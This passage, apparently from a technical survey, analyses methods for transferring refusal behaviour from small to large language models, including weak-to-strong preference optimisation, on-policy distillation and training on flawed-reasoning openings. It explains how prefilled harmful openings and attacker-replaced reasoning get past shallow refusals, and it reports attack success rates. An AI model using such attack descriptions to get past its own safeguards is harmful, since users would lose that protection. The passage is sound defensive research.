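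At α = 1 this is ordinary generation from the aligned small model, and lower values favour whatever alignment made more likely. The large model first learns to imitate the resulting replies, then goes through DPO with those replies as preferred and its own as rejected. In tests on general instructions, replies generated with α at 0.5 or below beat those generated with higher values, and the trained models improved by about 16.5% on average over the models they started from. But a well-aligned small model refuses a harmful request from the first token, so the data would contain no recoveries unless the developer gave the small model harmful openings to continue. Some of the rejected replies might be harmful, and DPO would then penalise that text, though such pairs contain no examples of breaking off a harmful reply partway through.

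Some methods, such as the one in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), compute the log-ratio on the large model's own replies instead of a fixed dataset. These methods have a different version of this problem.

A practical objection to WSPO is that a developer who has recovery texts could train the large model on them directly. To be worth using, WSPO would have to preserve ability better than direct training, or transfer information about when to refuse that the texts do not contain. The second is possible because in supervised training every recovery text pushes the model towards refusing, while under WSPO the push depends on how much the small model's alignment favours refusing at that point. If the small model had learned not to break off a harmless chemistry answer, its log-ratio on an unnecessary refusal there would be low or negative, and the large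 model could also learn not to break off.

### Where in a reply the change falls

The loss has a further weakness when it matches the log-ratio of a whole reply. This argument is also an inference.

Suppose a dataset includes a harmful reply of twenty tokens, and a deeply aligned small model has lowered the log-probability of each token by 1, for a total change of −20. At γ = 1, the large model reaches zero loss on this reply if it also lowers each token by 1, or if it lowers the first token by 20 and leaves the other nineteen unchanged. Either way, the whole reply becomes about 485 million times less likely. But if someone supplies the first ten tokens, the small model makes the remaining ten about 22,000 times less likely than before alignment, while a large model that lowered only the first token gives them the same probability as before training.

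A preferred reply has the same ambiguity. The large model can reach a positive total by making the first word of a refusal much more likely, or by making many words slightly more likely.

Whether training would end up at the shallow solution depends on the gradient. For this loss, the push on the logit of each token in the reply has size

2γ · | γ · (large model's log-ratio) − (small model's log-ratio) | · (1 − p)

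where p is the large model's current probability for that token. Everything before the last factor is the same for all tokens in the reply. When training raises a refusal, the opening word might have p = 0.02 and a later, predictable word p = 0.95. The opening then gets a push about twenty times as strong. Once the total is right, the shared factor is zero and training stops everywhere, including at positions that have barely moved. Lyu and colleagues proved their result on weak late gradients for supervised fine-tuning and DPO and not for this loss, but the factor 1 − p that drives it is the same.

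Lowering the probability of a harmful reply is less one-sided. If a later token starts at p = 0.5, the push on it is half as strong as the push on a very unlikely first token, and it strengthens as the token's probability falls. The reduction would probably spread over much of the reply. Putting all of the −20 on one token is the extreme that the loss allows, and real training would be less concentrated.

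Matching each token's log-ratio separately would remove the ambiguity:

minimise over p: E[ Σ_t ( γ · large model's log-ratio at t − small model's log-ratio at t )² ]

In the example, this loss is still zero for the even spread, but it is 19² + 19 × 1² = 380 for the concentrated change. *TokenRatio* (2026) gives some theoretical support for working at the token level. It proves that a model with enough capacity recovers the optimal policy by matching preference ratios token by token, though it covers ordinary preference data and does not involve a small model. A per-token loss requires the two models to share a vocabulary, or a way to align their tokens.

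A developer could also keep the whole-reply loss and choose texts that constrain the solution. Whole-reply probabilities determine every token's probability if the dataset contains all possible replies, so the ambiguity comes from having too few texts that share an opening and then diverge. Suppose the dataset also contains a reply with the same first five harmful tokens, followed by a refusal that contributes +6. Its total is −5 + 6 = +1. A large model that had put −20 on the first token would now need +21 from the refusal. If the refusal's probability starts at 0.001, raising it to 1 adds only 6.9, so the model can't fit both texts with the shallow solution.

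Counting the harmful fragment as part of the request solves most of the problem for recovery examples. If a large model then puts nearly all of the change on the refusal's first word, it changes the right word, because that is where it has to leave the harmful reply. The fragments need to vary in length so that the switch to refusal happens at many depths.

### What ordinary preference data put into the reward

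Both arguments assume a deep small model. But if that model was trained mostly on ordinary preference pairs, its learned reward may depend largely on how replies begin. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested how much of each reply a model needs to learn which one people prefer. They cut both replies in every pair to the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of their tokens and trained separate reward models, built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, on the shortened pairs. The table gives accuracy (%) on RewardBench, a set of reply pairs with a known better answer. Humans wrote the replies in SHP, and language models wrote those in the other datasets.

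| Training data | Test | Whole replies | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | All | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 69.9 |
| Skywork | Safety | 82.2 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 80.3 |
| UltraFeedback | All | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 63.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Safety | 74.2 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 67.6 |
| RLHFlow | All | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 55.6 |
| RLHFlow | Safety | 67.3 | 66.2 | 64.4 | 60.8 |
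| SHP | All | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 67.1 |
| SHP | Safety | 79.1 | 80.5 | 78.3 | 75.9 |

Using only the first half of each reply worked almost as well as using the whole reply. On Skywork, even the first quarter was nearly enough for safety, which makes sense if the better reply is often a refusal and the opening words show that it is one.

The pattern in these explicit reward models also holds for log-ratios. Qi, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on the Skywork pairs. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 21.5% before training, 24.9% after training on whole replies, 25.2% after training on the first half of each reply, and 21.1% after training on the first quarter. They also used the implicit reward of an existing DPO-trained Llama model to rank pairs of shortened replies. The rankings agreed better with human preferences as the replies got longer, but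 agreement was already high with only the early part. The KL divergence between that model and its reference was highest at the first tokens and then fell, as Qi, Panda and colleagues had found for safety.

The result is weaker than the word "shallow" suggests. A quarter of a 400-token reply is 100 tokens, far more than the handful on which a shallow refusal depends. In a separate test on four UltraFeedback tasks, accuracy averaged 70.5% using only the first tenth of each reply, compared with 88% using whole replies. If the first half of a reply is enough to rank it, the second half may repeat the same evidence. Qi, Qiu and colleagues warn that training on shortened replies improves scores but may move a model further from human values.

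In the shortening test, the pairs used to train a small model on recoveries differ from ordinary pairs. Suppose both replies in a pair start with the same thirty harmful tokens, then one refuses and the other continues. If both are cut at thirty tokens, they are identical, so no reward can rank them better than chance. The small model therefore has to learn from later tokens, which ordinary pairs hardly require. But a few hundred recovery pairs in a dataset of 80,000 would barely change the overall accuracy, whether or not the small model learned from them. Before using such a model for WSPO, a developer would do better to measure how far its log-ratio for refusing exceeds its log-ratio for continuing after each harmful fragment.

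### Wording and meaning

Even a log-ratio that favours recovery may favour only one way of phrasing it. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit and explicit reward models trained from the same language models, with the same data and loss. An explicit reward model scores a reply by multiplying the hidden state at the end of the reply by learned weights.

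In their simplest experiment, the researchers asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. They wrote four replies that agreed, which they treated as preferred, and four that disagreed. After training, both types of reward ranked these replies perfectly. The researchers then reworded the replies without changing their meaning. The explicit reward models still had 100% accuracy, while the implicit ones had 2.2% on the training requests and 1.9% on new ones, averaged over four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Guessing would give 50%, so training had reversed the implicit reward's preference on nearly every reworded pair.

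The cause is that tokens share a fixed total of probability. Training makes the exact words of a preferred reply more likely, and some of that probability comes from other words that would fit in the same place, including synonyms. Making the words of a rejected reply less likely also frees probability for its paraphrases. Explicit reward models avoid this because they work from hidden states, which tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. Razin and colleagues also analyse a simplified case in which replies are one token long and training does not change the hidden states. They prove that the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of tokens that never appeared in the training data stays at exactly 50%, however long training lasts. An explicit reward can generalise to those tokens if the hidden states are well organised.

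An example with three possible next words after a harmful fragment shows the danger for recoveries. The probabilities are again made up. Suppose every recovery example from the small model refuses with "I cannot".

| Next word | Before alignment | After alignment | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.001 | 0.9 | +6.8 |
| "Sorry" | 0.001 | 0.0005 | −0.7 |
| Continues the harmful answer | 0.998 | 0.0995 | −2.3 |

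The small model is now safe, since it refuses 90% of the time, and its log-ratio is still higher for "Sorry" than for continuing. But WSPO sets a target for each reply instead of ranking replies, so a dataset in which a recovery begins with "Sorry" would train the large model to make that recovery rarer. A logit shift would do less harm here because it applies to all the words at once, so the large model would move towards "I".

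The obvious precaution is to train the small model on recovery texts it wrote itself, or on refusals in many different wordings. The refusals in Qi, Panda and colleagues' recovery examples all came from one model, which nearly always opens with the same few words. Those examples were adequate for training one model directly, but they look too narrow as a source of reward for another.

New subjects seem to reduce the accuracy of implicit rewards less than new wording does. Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tested them on replies that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French and Spanish. The implicit rewards were less accurate than the explicit ones on these replies and on ordinary test replies. They did as well or better on mathematics and code, which differ in subject from the training data. Nobody has checked whether the same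 holds for refusals, but if it does, a small model whose recovery examples cover weapons and fraud might still produce a useful log-ratio on a harmful answer about poisons, provided the refusal uses familiar words.

Another of their experiments suggests that a small model can help train a large one on a task the small model cannot do itself. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer correct solutions to a graph puzzle, which asks for a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. Its implicit reward ranked the correct route higher in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward, yet the model never wrote a correct route itself. This is possible because the implicit reward is a log-ratio, which measures how much training changed a route's probability, and a probability can increase many times over and still be tiny.

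The same could happen with a recovery. If alignment raises the small model's probability of refusing after a harmful fragment from 0.0001 to 0.01, the model will still continue the harmful answer 99% of the time and do badly on a harmful-opening test. But its probability of refusing has risen by a factor of 100, a log-ratio of 4.6. Applying that factor to a large model that starts at 0.05 would give a target above 1 even at γ = 1, so training would push the large model to refuse almost every time.

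## Transferring a small model's log-ratio on the large model's own outputs

WSPO applies the small model's log-ratio only to texts collected in advance. Direct On-Policy Distillation (Direct-OPD), published in July 2026, applies it to the large model's own outputs. The large model generates a reply, the two small models score candidate tokens at every position, and training raises the probability of the tokens that the small model's own training favoured. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* presents this as a way to save computing power, because a developer can run reinforcement learning on a small model, which needs little computing power to generate text, and pass the result to larger ones.

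### From whole replies to single tokens

The objective is the one from preference training, with the small model's log-ratio as the reward:

maximise over p: E[ log( p_small(y | x) / p_small,ref(y | x) ) ] − β · KL( p(· | x) ‖ p_large,ref(· | x) )

The average E runs over replies that the large model p writes, and p_large,ref is the large model before this training. The derivation behind the log-ratio identity gives the best possible model, up to rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1:

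p*(y | x) ∝ p_large,ref(y | x) · ( p_small(y | x) / p_small,ref(y | x) )^(1/β)

At β = 1, the transfer multiplies the large model's probability of each reply by the same factor as training multiplied the small model's. Halving β squares that factor.

A reply's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so in principle each token should get credit for its own log-ratio and those of the tokens it leads to. Direct-OPD credits each token only with its own log-ratio. If the drift penalty also applies token by token, the best next-token distribution at each position is exactly the logit shift with strength 1/β. Direct-OPD therefore trains the large model's weights to reproduce roughly what a logit shift computes during generation. Because every position has its own score, the large model can't satisfy the objective by changing only the first token, as it could when matching a whole reply's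 total.

At each position, the method scores only the 16 tokens that the large model considers most likely. Let q(v) be the large model's probability for token v, rescaled to sum to 1 over those 16. Apart from the drift penalty, the update at that position is:

Σ q(v) · ( log p_small(v) − log p_small,ref(v) ) · ∇ log p(v), summed over the 16 tokens

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the large model's weights. Using all 16 tokens, not just the one the model wrote, makes the update less noisy. It also makes the effect of a token's log-ratio depend on how likely the large model already was to write that token.

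A good value of β is hard to choose in advance because the size of the log-ratio depends on how the small model was trained. Direct-OPD therefore adjusts β during training. At each update, it averages q(v) times the log-ratio over the batch, then raises β by 1% if the average is positive and lowers it by 1% if negative, keeping it between 0.5 and 2.5. Over a full vocabulary, this average is never positive if the large model's predictions match the small reference's, and never negative if they match the trained small model's. The penalty therefore tends to weaken while the large model still resembles the reference and strengthen once it resembles the trained small model.

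### Results in mathematics

The main pair of small models was R1-Distill-1.5B, which DeepSeek trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, and JustRL-1.5B, the same model after reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy (%) on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The first row shows the effect of reinforcement learning on the small model, and the other rows show the effect of Direct-OPD on the models that received the small model's log-ratio.

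| Model | AIME 2024, before | After | AIME 2025, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

R1-Distill-7B and Qwen3-4B improved even though they already outperformed the trained small model. Plain on-policy distillation, which trains the large model to imitate the small one on the large model's outputs, lowered R1-Distill-7B's AIME 2024 score from 56.7% to about 50%.

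The transfer to Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on eight A100 processors. For comparison, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on 32 processors for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and about twice as long for R1-Distill-7B. Training the small model first and transferring its log-ratio gave better results than training the 7-billion-parameter model directly for a similar time.

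The small models' log-ratio is a reliable training signal only under certain conditions. Training on the first 2,000 tokens of each reply changed the large model's behaviour well beyond that point. Training on 6,000 tokens moved it further in the direction of the log-ratio but gave lower accuracy after 40 updates (45.6%, compared with 48.8%). The researchers suggest that text late in a reply is unlike anything the small models would write, so their log-ratio can be large there without meaning much. A weak drift penalty causes a similar problem by letting the large model produce such text, while too strong a penalty stops it from learning. A higher average log-ratio during training did not reliably mean higher accuracy.

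### Which log-ratios transfer, and to which models

In *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (October 2026), Wu, Fu and colleagues varied the trained model, its reference and the large model. They call the method "any-to-any" transfer because a developer can choose the pair that supplies the log-ratio independently of the model that receives it. The reference need not be an earlier version of the trained model. The table shows some of the pairs they used to train Qwen3-8B, with gains in percentage points averaged over eight mathematics competitions.

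| Trained model / reference | Difference between them | Gain within the pair | Gain for Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B after / before | Reinforcement learning | 16.2 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-4B after / before | Reinforcement learning | 26.9 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-4B after / before | Supervised fine-tuning | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-1.7B | Size | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B / Qwen3-4B | Size | 0.6 | −1.0 |
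| Qwen3-8B / Qwen2.5-7B | Size and generation | 16.6 | 8.2 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that differences due to training for a task transfer well, while differences due to size alone transfer weakly or not at all. The evidence for the claim about size is weaker. Qwen3-8B is barely better than Qwen3-4B on these tests, so there was little to transfer, and the last pair, which they count as a difference in size, raised the target's scores by nearly as much as the first pair did. The supervised fine-tuning result matters most for refusals because developers usually teach recovery that way.

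The choice of reference affects what the large model learns. Wu and colleagues kept the trained Qwen3-4B but used an early checkpoint from its reinforcement learning as the reference. Qwen3-8B then gained only 9.6 points, compared with 26.8 with the original reference. The log-ratio left out what the early checkpoint had already learned. This fits the earlier argument that the reference must predate the small model's recovery training.

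The transfer did not work for every target model. The Qwen3-4B pair barely changed the accuracy of three Qwen2.5 models, by between −1.7 and +1.4 points. When Qwen2.5-3B was used as the reference instead, the same models gained 2.3 to 6.7 points. The similarity of the models' predictions did not explain which transfers worked. The pattern of successes and failures was the same for code generation, but the gains were mostly smaller. A small model that transfers its refusals to one large model might therefore fail with another, so a developer would have to test each combination.

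### Using the log-ratio only to speed up learning

*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* gives the small model a more limited role. The large model learns by reinforcement learning, with a program that checks its answers. Let g be the resulting push on the token scores at one position, and d the small models' log-ratio, centred on zero and scaled to length 1. The method replaces g with:

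g + λ · (d · g) · d

The product d · g measures how far the two directions agree. With λ at its usual value of 0.5, the part of g along d becomes 1.5 times as large, and the rest stays the same. The same scaling applies when g points against the log-ratio, but the method phases it in gradually. If g is zero, the result is also zero, so the small model affects how quickly the large one learns but not what counts as a good answer.

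With a Qwen3-4B teacher, Qwen3-8B averaged 51.9% on four mathematics tests, compared with 39.4% for plain reinforcement learning. Both figures are averaged over five points during training, so they reflect how fast the model learned as well as its final result. The researchers also ran Direct-OPD on one mathematics test and two sets of puzzles, where it averaged 37.8%, compared with 45.4% for plain reinforcement learning and 60.8% for their own method. They used the settings from the original Direct-OPD paper, even though they describe Direct-OPD as sensitive to the strength of the log-ratio, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

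The correction disappears when every output sampled for a request earns the same reward, because g is then zero. This would often happen in safety training, such as when the large model always refuses a request or always continues from a harmful opening. If the model recovers from an opening 1% of the time, a group of eight outputs contains a recovery only about 8% of the time. Direct-OPD avoids this because the log-ratio provides a signal even when all the outputs are equally harmful.

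### What would happen to refusals

These three studies test mathematics and code, with some logic puzzles and visual tasks. No published study appears to have used this kind of training to transfer refusals. What follows is an inference from how Direct-OPD works. It uses made-up probabilities and assumes a small model whose refusals last beyond the first tokens.

The large model has to write harmful text before the small models can score a recovery from it. Suppose the large model already refuses at the opening and begins a harmful answer once in a thousand tries. A run of 300 updates, with 64 harmful requests per update and four outputs per request, would produce 76,800 outputs but only about 77 harmful beginnings. An unaligned large model would begin many more harmful answers at first, but the log-ratio also favours refusing at the opening, so they would become rarer as training worked.

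Even when a harmful beginning does occur, the push towards refusal is weak. Take the earlier example in which, after twenty harmful tokens, alignment raises the small model's refusal probability from 0.02 to 0.90 and the large model's is 0.001. With "refuse" and "go on" as the only options, Direct-OPD's push on the score for refusing is:

p · (1 − p) · (log-ratio for refusing − log-ratio for going on) = 0.001 × 0.999 × 6.1 ≈ 0.006

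If the large model already refused half the time, the push would be 1.5, or 250 times as strong. At p = 0.001, supervised training on a recovery example would give a push of 1 − p, or 0.999.

With a real vocabulary, the refusal token may get no credit at all, because the small model's log-ratio is used only for the top 16 tokens. A token with a probability above 1/17, about 5.9%, is always among them, but "I", at 0.1%, may not be. The listed tokens would then all be ways of continuing the harmful answer, and training would mainly move probability towards whichever of them alignment had suppressed least. A similar problem made SSD switch from the intersection of two shortlists to their union.

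The adaptive penalty might help a little, though it would not add a missing token to the list. If most of a batch were harmful text that the large model readily continued, the average log-ratio would be negative and β would fall from 1 to 0.5 in about 70 updates. That corresponds to doubling the strength of a logit shift, with the same risk of more over-refusal.

### Safety training on a model's own outputs

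The sampling problem is less serious for models that often comply. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained reasoning models on their own outputs without supplying harmful openings. The teacher was a frozen copy of the same model with a safety prompt, and the student learned to match the teacher's next-token predictions without seeing the prompt. The table gives attack success rates (%) on harmful openings for 159 HarmBench requests. The supervised baseline learned from refusals the model itself wrote under a safety prompt.

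| Model | Before | Supervised | On its own outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.2 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 26.6 | 8.2 | 0.4 |

Before training, Qwen3-1.7B gave harmful replies to 63.0% of ordinary HarmBench requests and Qwen3-8B to 35.7%, so the teacher had plenty of harmful text to correct. A large model that rarely complies with harmful requests would provide much less. The supervised baseline also did far better than plain refusals did for Llama-2 in Lyu and colleagues' control run, so not all of the protection comes from training on the model's own outputs. This difference may be because the Qwen3 models reason before they refuse.

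Fu and colleagues' loss also avoids the weak push on rare tokens. Half of it is KL( teacher ‖ student ), whose push on a token's score is the teacher's probability minus the student's. If the teacher refuses with probability 0.90 and the student with 0.001, the push is about 0.9. A developer could use this loss to transfer a log-ratio by computing the logit-shifted distribution and then training the large model to match it. In the running example, the push towards refusal would start at about 0.31 for a shift of strength 1 and 0.99 for strength 2, instead of 0.006. This too is an inference, though the reverse-distillation paper's comparison includes a method that trains on a similar shifted target, and that method averaged 49.2%, well above Direct-OPD.

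Another way to avoid the shortlist is to choose the tokens in advance. In *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026), the loss covers 50 tokens that a refusing teacher strongly favours, regardless of the student's own top choices. Training on 100 harmful requests cut the average attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 4.6% to 1.5% across seven sets of requests. But the loss multiplies each term by the student's probability for that token, so the push on a refusal word with probability 0.001 would again be only about 0.006, even though the word would always be on the list.

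### Starting from flawed reasoning

A developer can solve the sampling problem by supplying the harmful beginnings. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for reasoning models with a method called RECAP. For half of the safety training requests, another model writes the first part of the reasoning, usually 500 words. This text leans towards complying if the request is harmful and towards refusing if it is harmless. The model in training continues from there, and its reward depends on the final answer. RECAP trains the model only on the tokens it writes after the supplied text.

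The table shows the percentage of safe answers on StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and a helpfulness score on XSTest. Plain reinforcement learning used the same requests without the flawed openings.

| Model | Training | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, flawed opening | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 57.8 | 45.1 | 24.4 | 90.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Plain reinforcement learning | 96.8 | 79.2 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
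| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 88.8 | 91.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 68.7 | 49.2 | 34.4 | 96.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Plain reinforcement learning | 99.0 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 96.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | RECAP | 99.0 | 98.1 | 91.7 | 96.8 |

On ordinary harmful requests, plain reinforcement learning did almost as well as RECAP. With flawed openings, the gap grew to nearly 20 points, as the sampling argument predicts for models that have learned to start safely. RECAP also remained robust when an attacker replaced the entire reasoning (98.1% for the Llama model, compared with 70.3%) or told the model to start again and inserted the same flawed reasoning up to three times.

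The benefit on other jailbreaks may depend on the setup. Fixed unsafe openings did not help on WildJailbreak in the Self-ReSET experiments, but Peng and colleagues found a clear improvement for both their models.

In their variations on the recipe, supplying flawed reasoning for every safety request worked less well than supplying it for half, because the model no longer learned to begin safely by itself. Supplying safe openings worked less well than supplying none, since the model could earn its reward by following them. The openings don't have to come from a closely related model. Qwen3-4B gave 99.7% safe answers after flawed openings whether a Llama model or a Qwen-based model had written the training openings, so a developer could write one set and reuse it.

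RECAP trains the large model without using a small one. To turn it into a transfer method, a developer could keep the flawed openings and replace the reward with the small model's log-ratio on the tokens that follow. This would score the large model's recovery in every output with a flawed opening, but the refusal token would still have to be on the large model's shortlist.

The openings also need to be short enough for the small model to give good guidance. In *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is again a safety-prompted copy of the student. The student wrote the first part of a reply to a harmful request, and the researchers measured how often the teacher could finish it safely. This "teacher rescue rate" fell sharply as the student's part grew longer. With fixed training lengths, the average safety score of Qwen3-1.7B rose from 80.3% at 32 tokens to 85.1% at 512, then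 fell to 82.8% at 1,024. The score was 86.1% when training started at 128 tokens and moved to 1,024 once the teacher could rescue at least 75% of replies of that length.

Before training, a developer could run the same test on a small model's log-ratio by applying it to the large model as a logit shift, supplying harmful openings of different lengths and measuring how often the combined system recovers. Training could begin with the lengths from which this system usually recovers and add longer ones as the large model improves.
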